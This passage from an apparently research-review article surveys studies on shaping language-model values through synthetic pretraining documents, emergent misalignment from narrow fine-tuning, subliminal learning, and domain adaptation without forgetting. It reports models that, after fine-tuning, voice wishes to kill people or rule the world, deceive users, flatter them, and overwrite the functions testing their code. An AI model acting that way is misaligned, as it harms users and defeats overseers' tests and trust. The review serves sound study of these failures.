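The model trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better than the other model. It also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Adding the comments late did not improve results on the dilemmas, but it worked at least as well as adding them early for making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. With a smaller model and a fifth of the pretraining text, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, so experiments on small models may underestimate the benefit of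 starting early.

This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from documents added late in training. But their documents closely resembled the test questions, while the comments responded to ordinary web text. A model may be able to learn late in training how an AI should act in a familiar kind of scenario, but need longer exposure to apply a value in unfamiliar ones. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

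The early comments helped on the dilemmas only when the assistant in the later chat training spoke in the same reflective manner as the comments. With the original replies from standard chat datasets, the benefit largely disappeared. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every chat that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after the full chat training, while a model without comments never cited them. So some of what a model learns from documents affects how it behaves as an assistant without a demonstration, but much of it does not.

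The comments also had to be in the first person. In tests on the smaller model, third-person comments hardly improved how well it followed the constitution. This suggests showing the assistant's point of view works better than describing the right values from outside. But a 53-token comment has little room for description, and the much longer documents in the Anthropic studies did change behavior.

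### Could a model recognise the documents as fabricated?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative blog post, argues that training on synthetic documents may stop working, or do harm, as models become more capable. Language models are good at working out where a text came from. They could notice that thousands of articles about admirable AI resemble machine-written text and describe events that no other document mentions. A model that later learns how developers train assistants might conclude that its makers had tried to deceive it. Its training data would also include many stories about people who rebel after discovering that their parents or rulers raised them on lies. If the model took on that role, the training would have caused the distrust it was meant to prevent.

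Some of the documents in these studies make false claims about the world. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used templates in which an institution, drawn at random from a list, had confirmed the benefits of considering animal welfare. They found these appeals to authority especially effective.

Commenters on the post point out that there is no direct evidence for this chain of events. The results of Slocum and colleagues also suggest that models give little weight to a document's stated source. A model would have to recognise the documents during training, when it has little awareness of its situation, or remember them in detail later. Developers use synthetic text for many purposes, so the model would have no obvious reason to single out these documents.

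The author answers that Slocum and colleagues used far less text than Tice and colleagues, who generated 11 billion tokens of documents. A more capable model with a more consistent picture of the world might also represent many of the documents differently from real knowledge, as current models already do with implausible claims. Existing experiments can't rule this out because their models may be too weak to show the effect.

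Developers can at least avoid the deception. One commenter suggests telling the model directly that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and the author agrees that this would be worth doing. Developers can also write documents that truthfully describe what they want the model to be like, instead of inventing reports of how it already behaves. Kutasov and colleagues tried both kinds, and each taught the constitution better than chats did. Their stories were clearly fictional, and 14 million tokens of them still reduced harmful behavior significantly.

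## When the training spreads further than intended

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior far outside that subject. Developers want the effect to spread when they are teaching a model values, but they usually want other fine-tuning to affect only the task it was meant for. A hospital that trains an assistant to write discharge letters, for example, doesn't expect the assistant's advice about money to change. In the best-known case of unintended spread, the model was trained on computer code.

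### Insecure code and broad harm

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several well-behaved assistants on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful replies to ordinary requests. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made for programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) adds that GPT-4o expressed a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

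In two control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user's request said it was for teaching. So fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, is not enough to cause the effect. It seems to depend on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had no reason to want it.

The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues first reported a rate of about 20% misaligned answers, based on eight questions they picked afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed this sentence by describing an end to the friendship, while the copy trained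 on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

They compared such pairs for 12 open models, training each copy twice with different random seeds. Only two models were clearly worse after insecure code in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more were worse in one run. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), found lower alignment scores after insecure code in all four models they tested, but these were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models.

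Smaller models can also become misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice instead of code. The models then gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

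Two of Schreiber and Goldstein's three partial cases were base models, which had no assistant training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note that Betley and colleagues also saw signs of the effect in a pretrained model. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the cause isn't only the loss of earlier safety training.

### Harmless data with odd effects

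The training data doesn't have to be harmful. Betley and colleagues later called the wider pattern, in which training on narrow behavior leads to broader behavior, "weird generalization". A mild example is the model that was trained only on poems but also answers every other kind of request.

In 2025, Woodruff trained models on data in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes. For example, a user might ask what music the assistant likes, and it answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, but the models became misaligned on unrelated questions.

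In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from training data written by a teacher model that has the trait, even when the data looks unrelated to it. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment can spread this way through ordinary replies. They misaligned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, had it answer harmless prompts, and used another model to filter out misaligned replies. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining replies.

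The student gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of the test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teacher. When the teacher had answered mathematics problems instead, the student's figure was 25.6%. These results matter for instruction tuning because developers often use one model to write another's replies. Developers may not be able to tell what a model will learn from those replies by reading or filtering them. But in these experiments the teacher and student started from the same model, so the results provide little evidence about replies written by an unrelated model.

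### Villains in documents and in pairs

If training on bad replies can make a model broadly harmful, training on text about bad people might do the same. Vetter and colleagues tested this with human-written web pages. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, each responding to some kind of text. They looked for features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens, checked which ones could cause misalignment, and ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated those features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

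The team then made two training sets from the highest-ranked pages. For the first, one language model wrote a request to fit each page, and another removed the web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. For the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request and reply for each page, using the page only as a starting point. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate, with the harmful medical advice for comparison.

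| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written pages as replies | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs from the same pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| 5,400 pairs of harmful medical advice | 35.00% | 5.42% |

Training on synthetic pairs based on random web pages led to misaligned answers only 3.96% of the time, so the subject of the pages accounts for much of the effect. The effect also carried over between models. Gemma 2 9B gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time after training on pairs made from pages selected using Gemma 3's features.

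Raw text may still be unsafe. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and models trained on the human-written pages often couldn't give a coherent answer. Such models score low on misalignment whatever else they have learned. In a further test, the researchers trained models on the uncleaned pages, each as the reply to "Tell me about this", and the output often resembled web text instead of an answer. Random web pages did similar damage, which suggests that the format caused most of it and that the content about villains caused very little.

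None of these runs was domain adaptation in the usual sense, either. Even the uncleaned pages appeared in the assistant's turn of a chat, and a thousand pages is a tiny corpus. A fairer test would be to train a base model on far more of this text, then teach it to answer requests before asking the questions. Vetter and colleagues say they lacked the computing budget for this.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of structure and author, because the synthetic pairs differ from the web pages in both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The result for upvoted answers is odd and may partly reflect general damage to the model, since the alignment score also falls when an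 answer makes little sense. Still, the question-and-answer format seems to matter more than who wrote the text.

### The same content as advice or as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to change only the format. They rewrote bad medical advice and the odd tastes as programming exercises. For example, the question about music became a request for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind, and the function returned the sentence about recorder solos. They also turned the insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for advice. The code format caused less misalignment than the advice format, reducing the rate by 52.5% on average.

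This is good evidence that format matters, but both versions were request-reply pairs, so it isn't direct evidence about documents. The content also differed slightly between the versions. In one example, the original reply contains a flawed check on web addresses. In the advice version, the assistant also dismisses the fix as fussy, which makes the bad intent or carelessness easier to see.

Askin and colleagues found a related pattern by varying subject and task separately. They trained each model on harmful replies from one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Misalignment usually spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because the assistant tells the user what to do in both. A developer who trains a model on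 medical advice should therefore test its financial advice as well as its other medical work.

### Documents about reward hacking

As in the experiments on values, documents can change a model's behavior without demonstrating the new behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work from Anthropic in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without achieving its purpose. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a world in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets used similar vocabulary to discuss reward hacking, and neither demonstrated it.

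They trained several pretrained models on 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second, going over the text three times. The models then did office tasks that could elicit cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from a list of its specifications. The table shows how often the two most capable models cheated.

| Model | Before | After "never" documents | After "often" documents |
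|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The pattern didn't hold for every model. One large model didn't cheat more after the "often" documents, and the smallest didn't cheat less after the "never" documents.

The team next gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. Afterward, the model trained on the "often" documents also deceived users more and was more likely to adjust its political answers to the user's views. In programming tasks, it tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without the documents, and it was the only model that succeeded.

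Training closer to what a real assistant receives removed nearly all the deception and test tampering. Some milder effects remained, and they were larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Training on either set of documents also made the models somewhat less capable.

The documents named Claude, so it isn't very surprising that models being trained as Claude applied them to their own behavior. But the "never" documents also had an unwanted effect on the largest model, raising the share of tasks in which it reasoned about maximizing its reward from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents described following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward, which also taught the model to consider reward.

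### A persona or a resemblance

Why should flawed code lead to talk of ruling the world? One explanation is that the model learns a persona. Pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, so a model can write as any of them. Suppose that $c$ stands for a character and that the model's replies are a mixture:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{request}) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(\text{reply} \mid \text{request}, c)$$

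Training on harmful replies could lower the loss by teaching the model each reply separately, or by raising $p(c)$ for malicious characters, who would have given such replies anyway. In the second case, these characters would then answer every other request too. This would explain why the harmful behavior doesn't spread in the control where the user wants insecure code for a class. A kind teacher might also write that code, so training on it need not favor malicious characters.

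Vetter and colleagues offer the strongest evidence for this among these studies. They used a technique called steering, adding one feature to the internal state of an ordinary, well-behaved Gemma 3 as it wrote. The feature responds to attempts to make an assistant play an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself. With it, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In Llama, steering also cut misaligned answers after bad medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%, by strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, but only about a fifth of the features the researchers had selected as promising did.

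Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the spread is ordinary generalization and that talk of personas obscures it. On their account, fine-tuning changes replies to a new prompt in proportion to how closely the prompt resembles the training data. They measured the distance between a prompt $x$ and the training data as

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h(x), \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the harmful training, and $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ is the average state over the training prompts. They then trained the model and had a judge model score how harmful its answers were to 822 real user prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. So prompts closer to the training data drew worse answers, and the researchers could predict this before training. For the models without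 harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

The figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise. They also reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be the most open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer.

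Distance to the training data also does not predict the effects of small changes in wording. Li, Dai and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could move the average harm score by more than 50 points out of 100.

To argue directly against personas, they compare fine-tuned models with models that were told to be evil. On average, the instructed models' harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), while the correlation for models trained on insecure code was −0.75 on the same prompts. The researchers also found that different datasets can change a model in different ways. In Olmo, the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice, but not after training on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing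 the direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's misaligned answers to 15.3%.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a single evil persona takes over the model, but a weaker version of the idea could still be true. Vetter and colleagues found several features that produced different kinds of misalignment, from megalomania to rigid views about gender, and a model might express one of them more strongly when a prompt resembles the training data. The resemblance would then explain which prompts bring out the misalignment, and the features would explain what kind appears.

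A third possibility is that harmful training wears away the earlier safety training, so that the model behaves like its pretrained version again. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, which fits this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions question by question and found that the scores correlated at only about 0.3 on the larger question sets, so a return to pretrained behavior could explain some of the misalignment but not most of it.

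### Predicting how far a trait will spread

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far the training spreads, leaving aside why it does. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, using many settings, and tested them on these subjects and others such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

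If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers with the trait in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another subject, the results followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose the slope $\beta$ is 0.5 and a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of cooking questions. If more training raises the medical figure to 84%, the formula predicts about 31% for cooking.

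Each pair of subjects had its own line, and models of different sizes and families all fell roughly on it. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's results from a line fitted to the other models, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. This suggests that the spread depends more on the data than on the model, which fits the similarity account better. But a persona that many models learned from similar pretraining text could produce the same pattern.

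Many common settings don't make training more specific. Changing the learning rate, the length of training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the LoRA rank mostly raised or lowered the trait in the training subject and other subjects together. When a model showed less of the trait in other subjects, this was mainly because it had also learned less of it in the training subject.

Sycophancy spread almost completely to other topics. Models trained to flatter users who asked legal questions flattered users who asked about finance or sport just as much.

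### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow training also changes how a model processes text unrelated to the training subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 random pieces of text before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the differences in the internal states on the first five tokens.

The researchers could tell from the average difference what the training had been about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they converted the difference into words and got terms like "culinary". When they added a multiple of it to the same model's internal state and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake-baking methods. An AI agent that could see such results worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could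 only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Most of the 33 models had learned from synthetic documents and the others from pairs or similar data, so both formats can leave these traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always leaning toward baking, because the training data contains no text where this would raise the loss. When they removed the trace, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

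The traces show that a narrow dataset can affect the model everywhere, even when its answers look unchanged. A model can carry a trace without behaving badly, and most of these models would have seemed normal in a chat about something else. Realistic domain training left a weaker trace, and broad chat training left little or none.

### Weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* after training models on ordinary instruction data. The effect varied with the model, the dataset and the format of the answers. Sometimes the training left refusals unchanged or even strengthened them. The damage can add up when developers train the same model for one field after another. Developers should therefore test refusals again after any fine-tuning, even on harmless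 data.

### Keeping a change narrow

The most obvious remedy is to mix in other data, as the Google DeepMind team did with its chats. Minder, Dumas and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 extra texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 80,000 the steered output was nearly back to normal. But the added text also made the models less likely to treat the implanted facts as true. This effect was largest in a small Llama model and much smaller in the other two. The experiment measured traces rather than misalignment, so it doesn't show how much ordinary text would prevent harmful answers.

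Developers can mix examples of safe replies into the training data to protect refusals. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and programming tasks in turn. The model's score on a combined measure of refusals, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. When safety examples made up 10% of the data, the score fell to 64.8, so the examples prevented a little under half of the loss. They also lowered performance in the three fields by 1.8 points.

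Guo and colleagues' own method did better. They used 500 examples to estimate which directions in the LoRA weights matter most for safe behavior. If the columns of $V$ are these directions and $g$ is the change that the new task calls for, the method keeps mainly the part of $g$ that leaves them alone:

$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

This kept the score at 85.2 when combined with occasional retraining on the safety examples and a penalty for changing replies to them. Performance in the three fields was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training, and each training step took about 18% longer.

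Training on good examples can repair a model that has already become misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that good replies from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, even when the harmful training had used a different combination. A developer therefore doesn't need to know exactly which data caused the misalignment.

Another approach is to restrict which parts of the model change. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. Unsafe medical advice spread less to other subjects when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three. For home repairs, the slope of the line was 0.37 instead of 0.63. In one Qwen model, training the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training all layers for every pair of subjects. The median reduction was 0.28, while changes to LoRA's rank or weight decay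 shifted the slope by at most 0.13.

This is one of the few remedies that reduce the spread without making the model learn less. But the advantage appeared only once the model had learned the behavior well, and the method didn't help with sycophancy. The researchers trained the model to give unsafe advice, so they didn't show that the last three layers can learn a useful skill equally well.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably worse than a copy trained on secure code. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held up until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. But in one run of Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy had learned only 75% of the task. With adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained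 one. Stopping early was also less reliable after medical training, where it avoided a related loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases.

This seems to contradict Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that shorter training reduces the spread mainly by reducing what the model learns. The two results may be compatible, because the last few percentage points cover a long part of the line. Going from 93% to 99.9% in the training subject means moving from about 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations. With a slope of 0.5, that could raise the rate elsewhere from 5% to 20%, even though the model would seem to have almost finished learning the task. Early stopping would then be worthwhile whenever the last few points don't matter much.

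Developers can also state the unwanted trait in the training prompt, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) call *Inoculation Prompting*. For example, the prompt might say that the assistant writes insecure code, and the developer removes that statement after training. This probably works because the prompt already makes the bad replies more likely, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without the prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction in misalignment from about 20% to 3% in a small version of GPT-4.1.

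The insecure code written for a class is an accidental example of the same method and shows its limits. The models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. Broad misalignment also returned in a small share of their answers to unrelated questions when Tan, Woodruff and colleagues told them that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. The same sentence had no such effect on the original model.

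Dubiński, Betley and colleagues measured the difference in a similar experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In a standard test, 0.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 7.3% when the prompt resembled the training context. On a question about being ruler of the world, 25.2% were misaligned. A developer who relied on the standard test would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

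The problem almost disappeared when the model being trained had written the insecure code itself, in response to the educational requests. Only 0.05% of its answers were then misaligned, even with the educational prompt. But without the educational context, training on the model's own code still produced broad misalignment.

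## Combining the two without losing earlier abilities

A company that wants an assistant for its own field often needs both kinds of training and has to choose an order. The standard order is to train on domain text first and do instruction tuning last, because the tuning can then repair any damage that the domain training did to the model's replies, which would go unrepaired if the domain training came last.

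The standard order also suits model spec midtraining, where the documents about values have to come before the pairs. Teaching facts is a partial exception, because a model can use more of the information in a text if it has already trained on questions. A developer may therefore want some pairs before the domain text as well as after it.

### Raw text after instruction tuning

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured what a model loses when the order is reversed. They collected about two million recent news articles and trained both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on up to 1 billion tokens from them. The table's IFEval column gives the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. Strict scoring in mathematics also requires the answer to be in a set form.

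| Model | IFEval | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths, lenient | School maths, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no news | 35.3 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, then 100 million tokens of news | 29.2 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, then 1 billion tokens of news | 22.6 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| Base, then 1 billion tokens of news, then weight difference added | 37.5 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 |

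After training on a billion tokens of news, the instruction-tuned model's IFEval score fell by more than a third. Jindal and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but the model's general knowledge score rose slightly, and its average over all the benchmarks fell only from 62.9 to 58.0.

They recommend the standard order instead. However, their main results don't include a model that trained on the news and then had fresh instruction tuning. The last row of the table uses a shortcut in place of that tuning. They also asked the models no questions about the news, so the experiment shows which abilities each route preserves but doesn't measure what the models learned from the news.

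### Adding instruction tuning back by subtraction

The shortcut avoids the expense of repeating the instruction tuning, for which Meta used about 10 million human-annotated examples with Llama 3. If $\theta_{\text{text}}$ stands for the weights of the base model after training on domain text, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{text}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

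The bracket contains everything that Meta's tuning changed, weight by weight. Adding it takes no instruction data and no further training.

The same sum can be written as $\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (\theta_{\text{text}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$, which is the instruction-tuned model plus the change in weights from training the base model on the news. So merging also applies domain training to an assistant. Unlike in the reverse order, the domain training is done on a base model, which has no assistant behavior to overwrite.

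The method requires the weights of both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, and some developers release only one. The difference between these weights must also be added to the same base model or a close relative, because the corresponding weights in an unrelated model have different functions. Adding Llama 3.1's difference to the Llama 3 base model gave an average score of 64.3, slightly better than Llama 3's own instruction-tuned version. But exchanging differences between two generations of Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on the base models by less than half a point.

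Merging can also fail because the two changes interfere. Let $a$ be the change from instruction tuning, $b$ the change from domain text, and $f$ some smooth measure of the model's behavior. Then, approximately,

$$f(\theta + a + b) - f(\theta + a) \approx f(\theta + b) - f(\theta) + a^{\top} H b$$

where $\theta$ is the base model and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$ at that point. The left side is the effect of the domain text on the assistant, and $f(\theta + b) - f(\theta)$ is its effect on the base model. Merging works well when the last term is small, and that term grows with the size of both changes.

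The strict mathematics scores suggest that it isn't always small. Training on a billion tokens of news lowered the base model's strict score by 10 points, but the merged model scored 25 points below the original assistant. About 15 points of the loss therefore came from combining the changes. The lenient score barely fell, so the merged model could still solve the problems but often gave the answer in the wrong form.

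### Putting pairs among the documents

Developers can also mix instruction-response pairs into the domain stage. An early version of this idea used fixed rules to turn documents into reading exercises. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) replaced the rules with a language model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write tasks about new passages, using existing datasets of passages with accompanying tasks. The model wrote about five pairs per passage, each about 52 tokens long, and the team placed them after the passage. They often joined several passages with similar tasks so the earlier ones could serve as solved examples. Every token counted toward the loss, as in ordinary domain adaptation.

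They trained Llama 3 8B on biomedical abstracts or financial news prepared in this way. They also included general instruction data in every training run. The table gives average scores on tasks from each field.

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| General instructions and raw text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| General instructions and text with rule-based exercises | 58.8 | 73.1 |
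| General instructions and text with model-written pairs | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Model-written pairs improved results beyond the gain from general instructions, while raw text did not. The pairs probably didn't add much medical knowledge, since the score on medical licensing questions fell from 40.6 to 38.0 with them, and to 35.5 with raw text. In finance, most of the pairs' advantage over raw text came from a single test on conversations about financial reports.

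Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, avoid writing new pairs. They hypothesize that using knowledge to answer questions is a general skill, which a model can learn from pairs on any subject and apply to the domain. They mix domain documents with general pairs, remove the chat markers, and train on all of it as plain text. They introduce the chat template afterward, in a short tuning stage that reuses a small selection of the same pairs so that it teaches the format without adding new facts.

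They also add a penalty against forgetting. Suppose a legal document gives a limitation period of "six" years where the original model would have predicted "three". The method swaps the original model's scores for these two words and leaves its scores for all other words alone. It then trains the new model toward the resulting probabilities as well as toward the text:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{text}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{swap}}$$

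Training Qwen2-7B on raw code alone lowered its programming score from 60.0 to 41.9. Mixing in the pairs prevented most of that drop, leaving the score at 58.5. Adding the penalty as well brought it to 60.2, so the full method roughly preserved the original ability rather than improving it.

The comparison overstates Mix-CPT's benefit, because the models trained on raw text had not yet been trained on any pairs. Jiang, Li and colleagues also gave both kinds of model instruction and preference tuning with data from the same sources. Mix-CPT then had the higher overall average in five of six comparisons, but its mean advantage was only about one point. The assistants released by the models' developers scored higher than any of these, so the quality of the final tuning probably mattered more than the stage at which the pairs were introduced.

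### What each kind of data erases

Training on raw text most visibly damages instruction following, but training on instruction-response pairs can do more damage to other abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama-2-7B base model on raw code, raw mathematical text, or pairs on one of these subjects. They measured learning with programming and school mathematics problems, and forgetting with multiple-choice questions on common sense and science, where a lower score means more forgetting.

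| Training data | Best score in the subject, all weights | Best score in the subject, LoRA | General score, all weights | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Pairs on code | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Raw mathematical text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Pairs on mathematics | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The general scores come from long runs, some of which continued after the subject score had peaked, so the table shows the direction of the trade-off but not its exact size. The LoRA runs used rank 256, except for the general score for code pairs, which comes from a run at rank 64.

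Models learned more from pairs than from raw text, but they also forgot more. The pair datasets were far smaller, with 73 and 103 million tokens repeated up to 16 times, while the raw-text runs used up to 20 billion tokens. The tests favored the pairs because the pairs were much more similar to the test problems. Some of the mathematics pairs were rewritten versions of training problems from the same benchmark.

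Compared with training all the weights, LoRA clearly reduced forgetting when models were trained on code, but hardly reduced it when they were trained on mathematics. Models trained with LoRA also learned much less from raw text. A developer who wants a model to absorb a large corpus may therefore have to train all the weights, but LoRA at a high rank can be enough for instruction-response pairs.

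LoRA doesn't reliably protect instruction following, which Biderman and colleagues did not include in their measure of forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on Galician with LoRA lowered its IFEval score by 45.6 points, compared with 25.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Smaller steps

In the same Galician test, reducing the learning rate kept the IFEval loss to 0.1 points, but the model also learned less Galician. Its answers beat the original model's in 77.5% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, down from 89.0% at the higher rate.

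Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found in most of their experiments that a lower learning rate gave a better trade-off between learning a new task and keeping general abilities. In one experiment, models learned to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. At a learning rate of one millionth, they learned the task about as well as at higher rates and kept much more of their general ability. Earlier studies that reported severe forgetting had often used rates 5 to 20 times as high.

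Their theory puts an upper limit on the damage. If training improves the loss in the domain by $\Delta$, using steps of size $\lambda$, the loss on general text rises by at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so the theory allows some forgetting however small the steps are.

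The constants depend mainly on tokens that the model finds very unlikely, so Lin and colleagues propose giving those tokens less weight in the loss. When they trained on the medical task at the low learning rate, this raised the average general score from 69.2 to 71.7 but lowered the task score from 53.4 to 50.1.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show how easily a developer can choose poor training settings. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. The settings that were best for chemistry alone raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points more than the best compromise did, but also lowered general ability by 7.1 points more.

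Law was harder, and careful settings didn't remove the conflict between learning the domain and keeping general ability. Ordinary tuning could raise scores on American bar exam questions by 23.3 points while lowering general ability by 9.9 points. When Joshi and colleagues limited that loss to 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3.

Most of the damage appeared in tasks where the model had to write something, such as following exact instructions, solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved predicted severe forgetting, so developers have to test the earlier abilities directly.

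### A teacher made from the same model

Another approach is to train the model on its own attempts, guided by a specialised copy of itself, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*. Ordinary instruction tuning instead trains a model to continue somebody else's answer, so when the model later writes its own and makes a small mistake, it may reach a point that no training example covered.

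They first train the copy, which they call the teacher, on pairs from the domain. Part of the teacher's loss gives each token in a reply the weight

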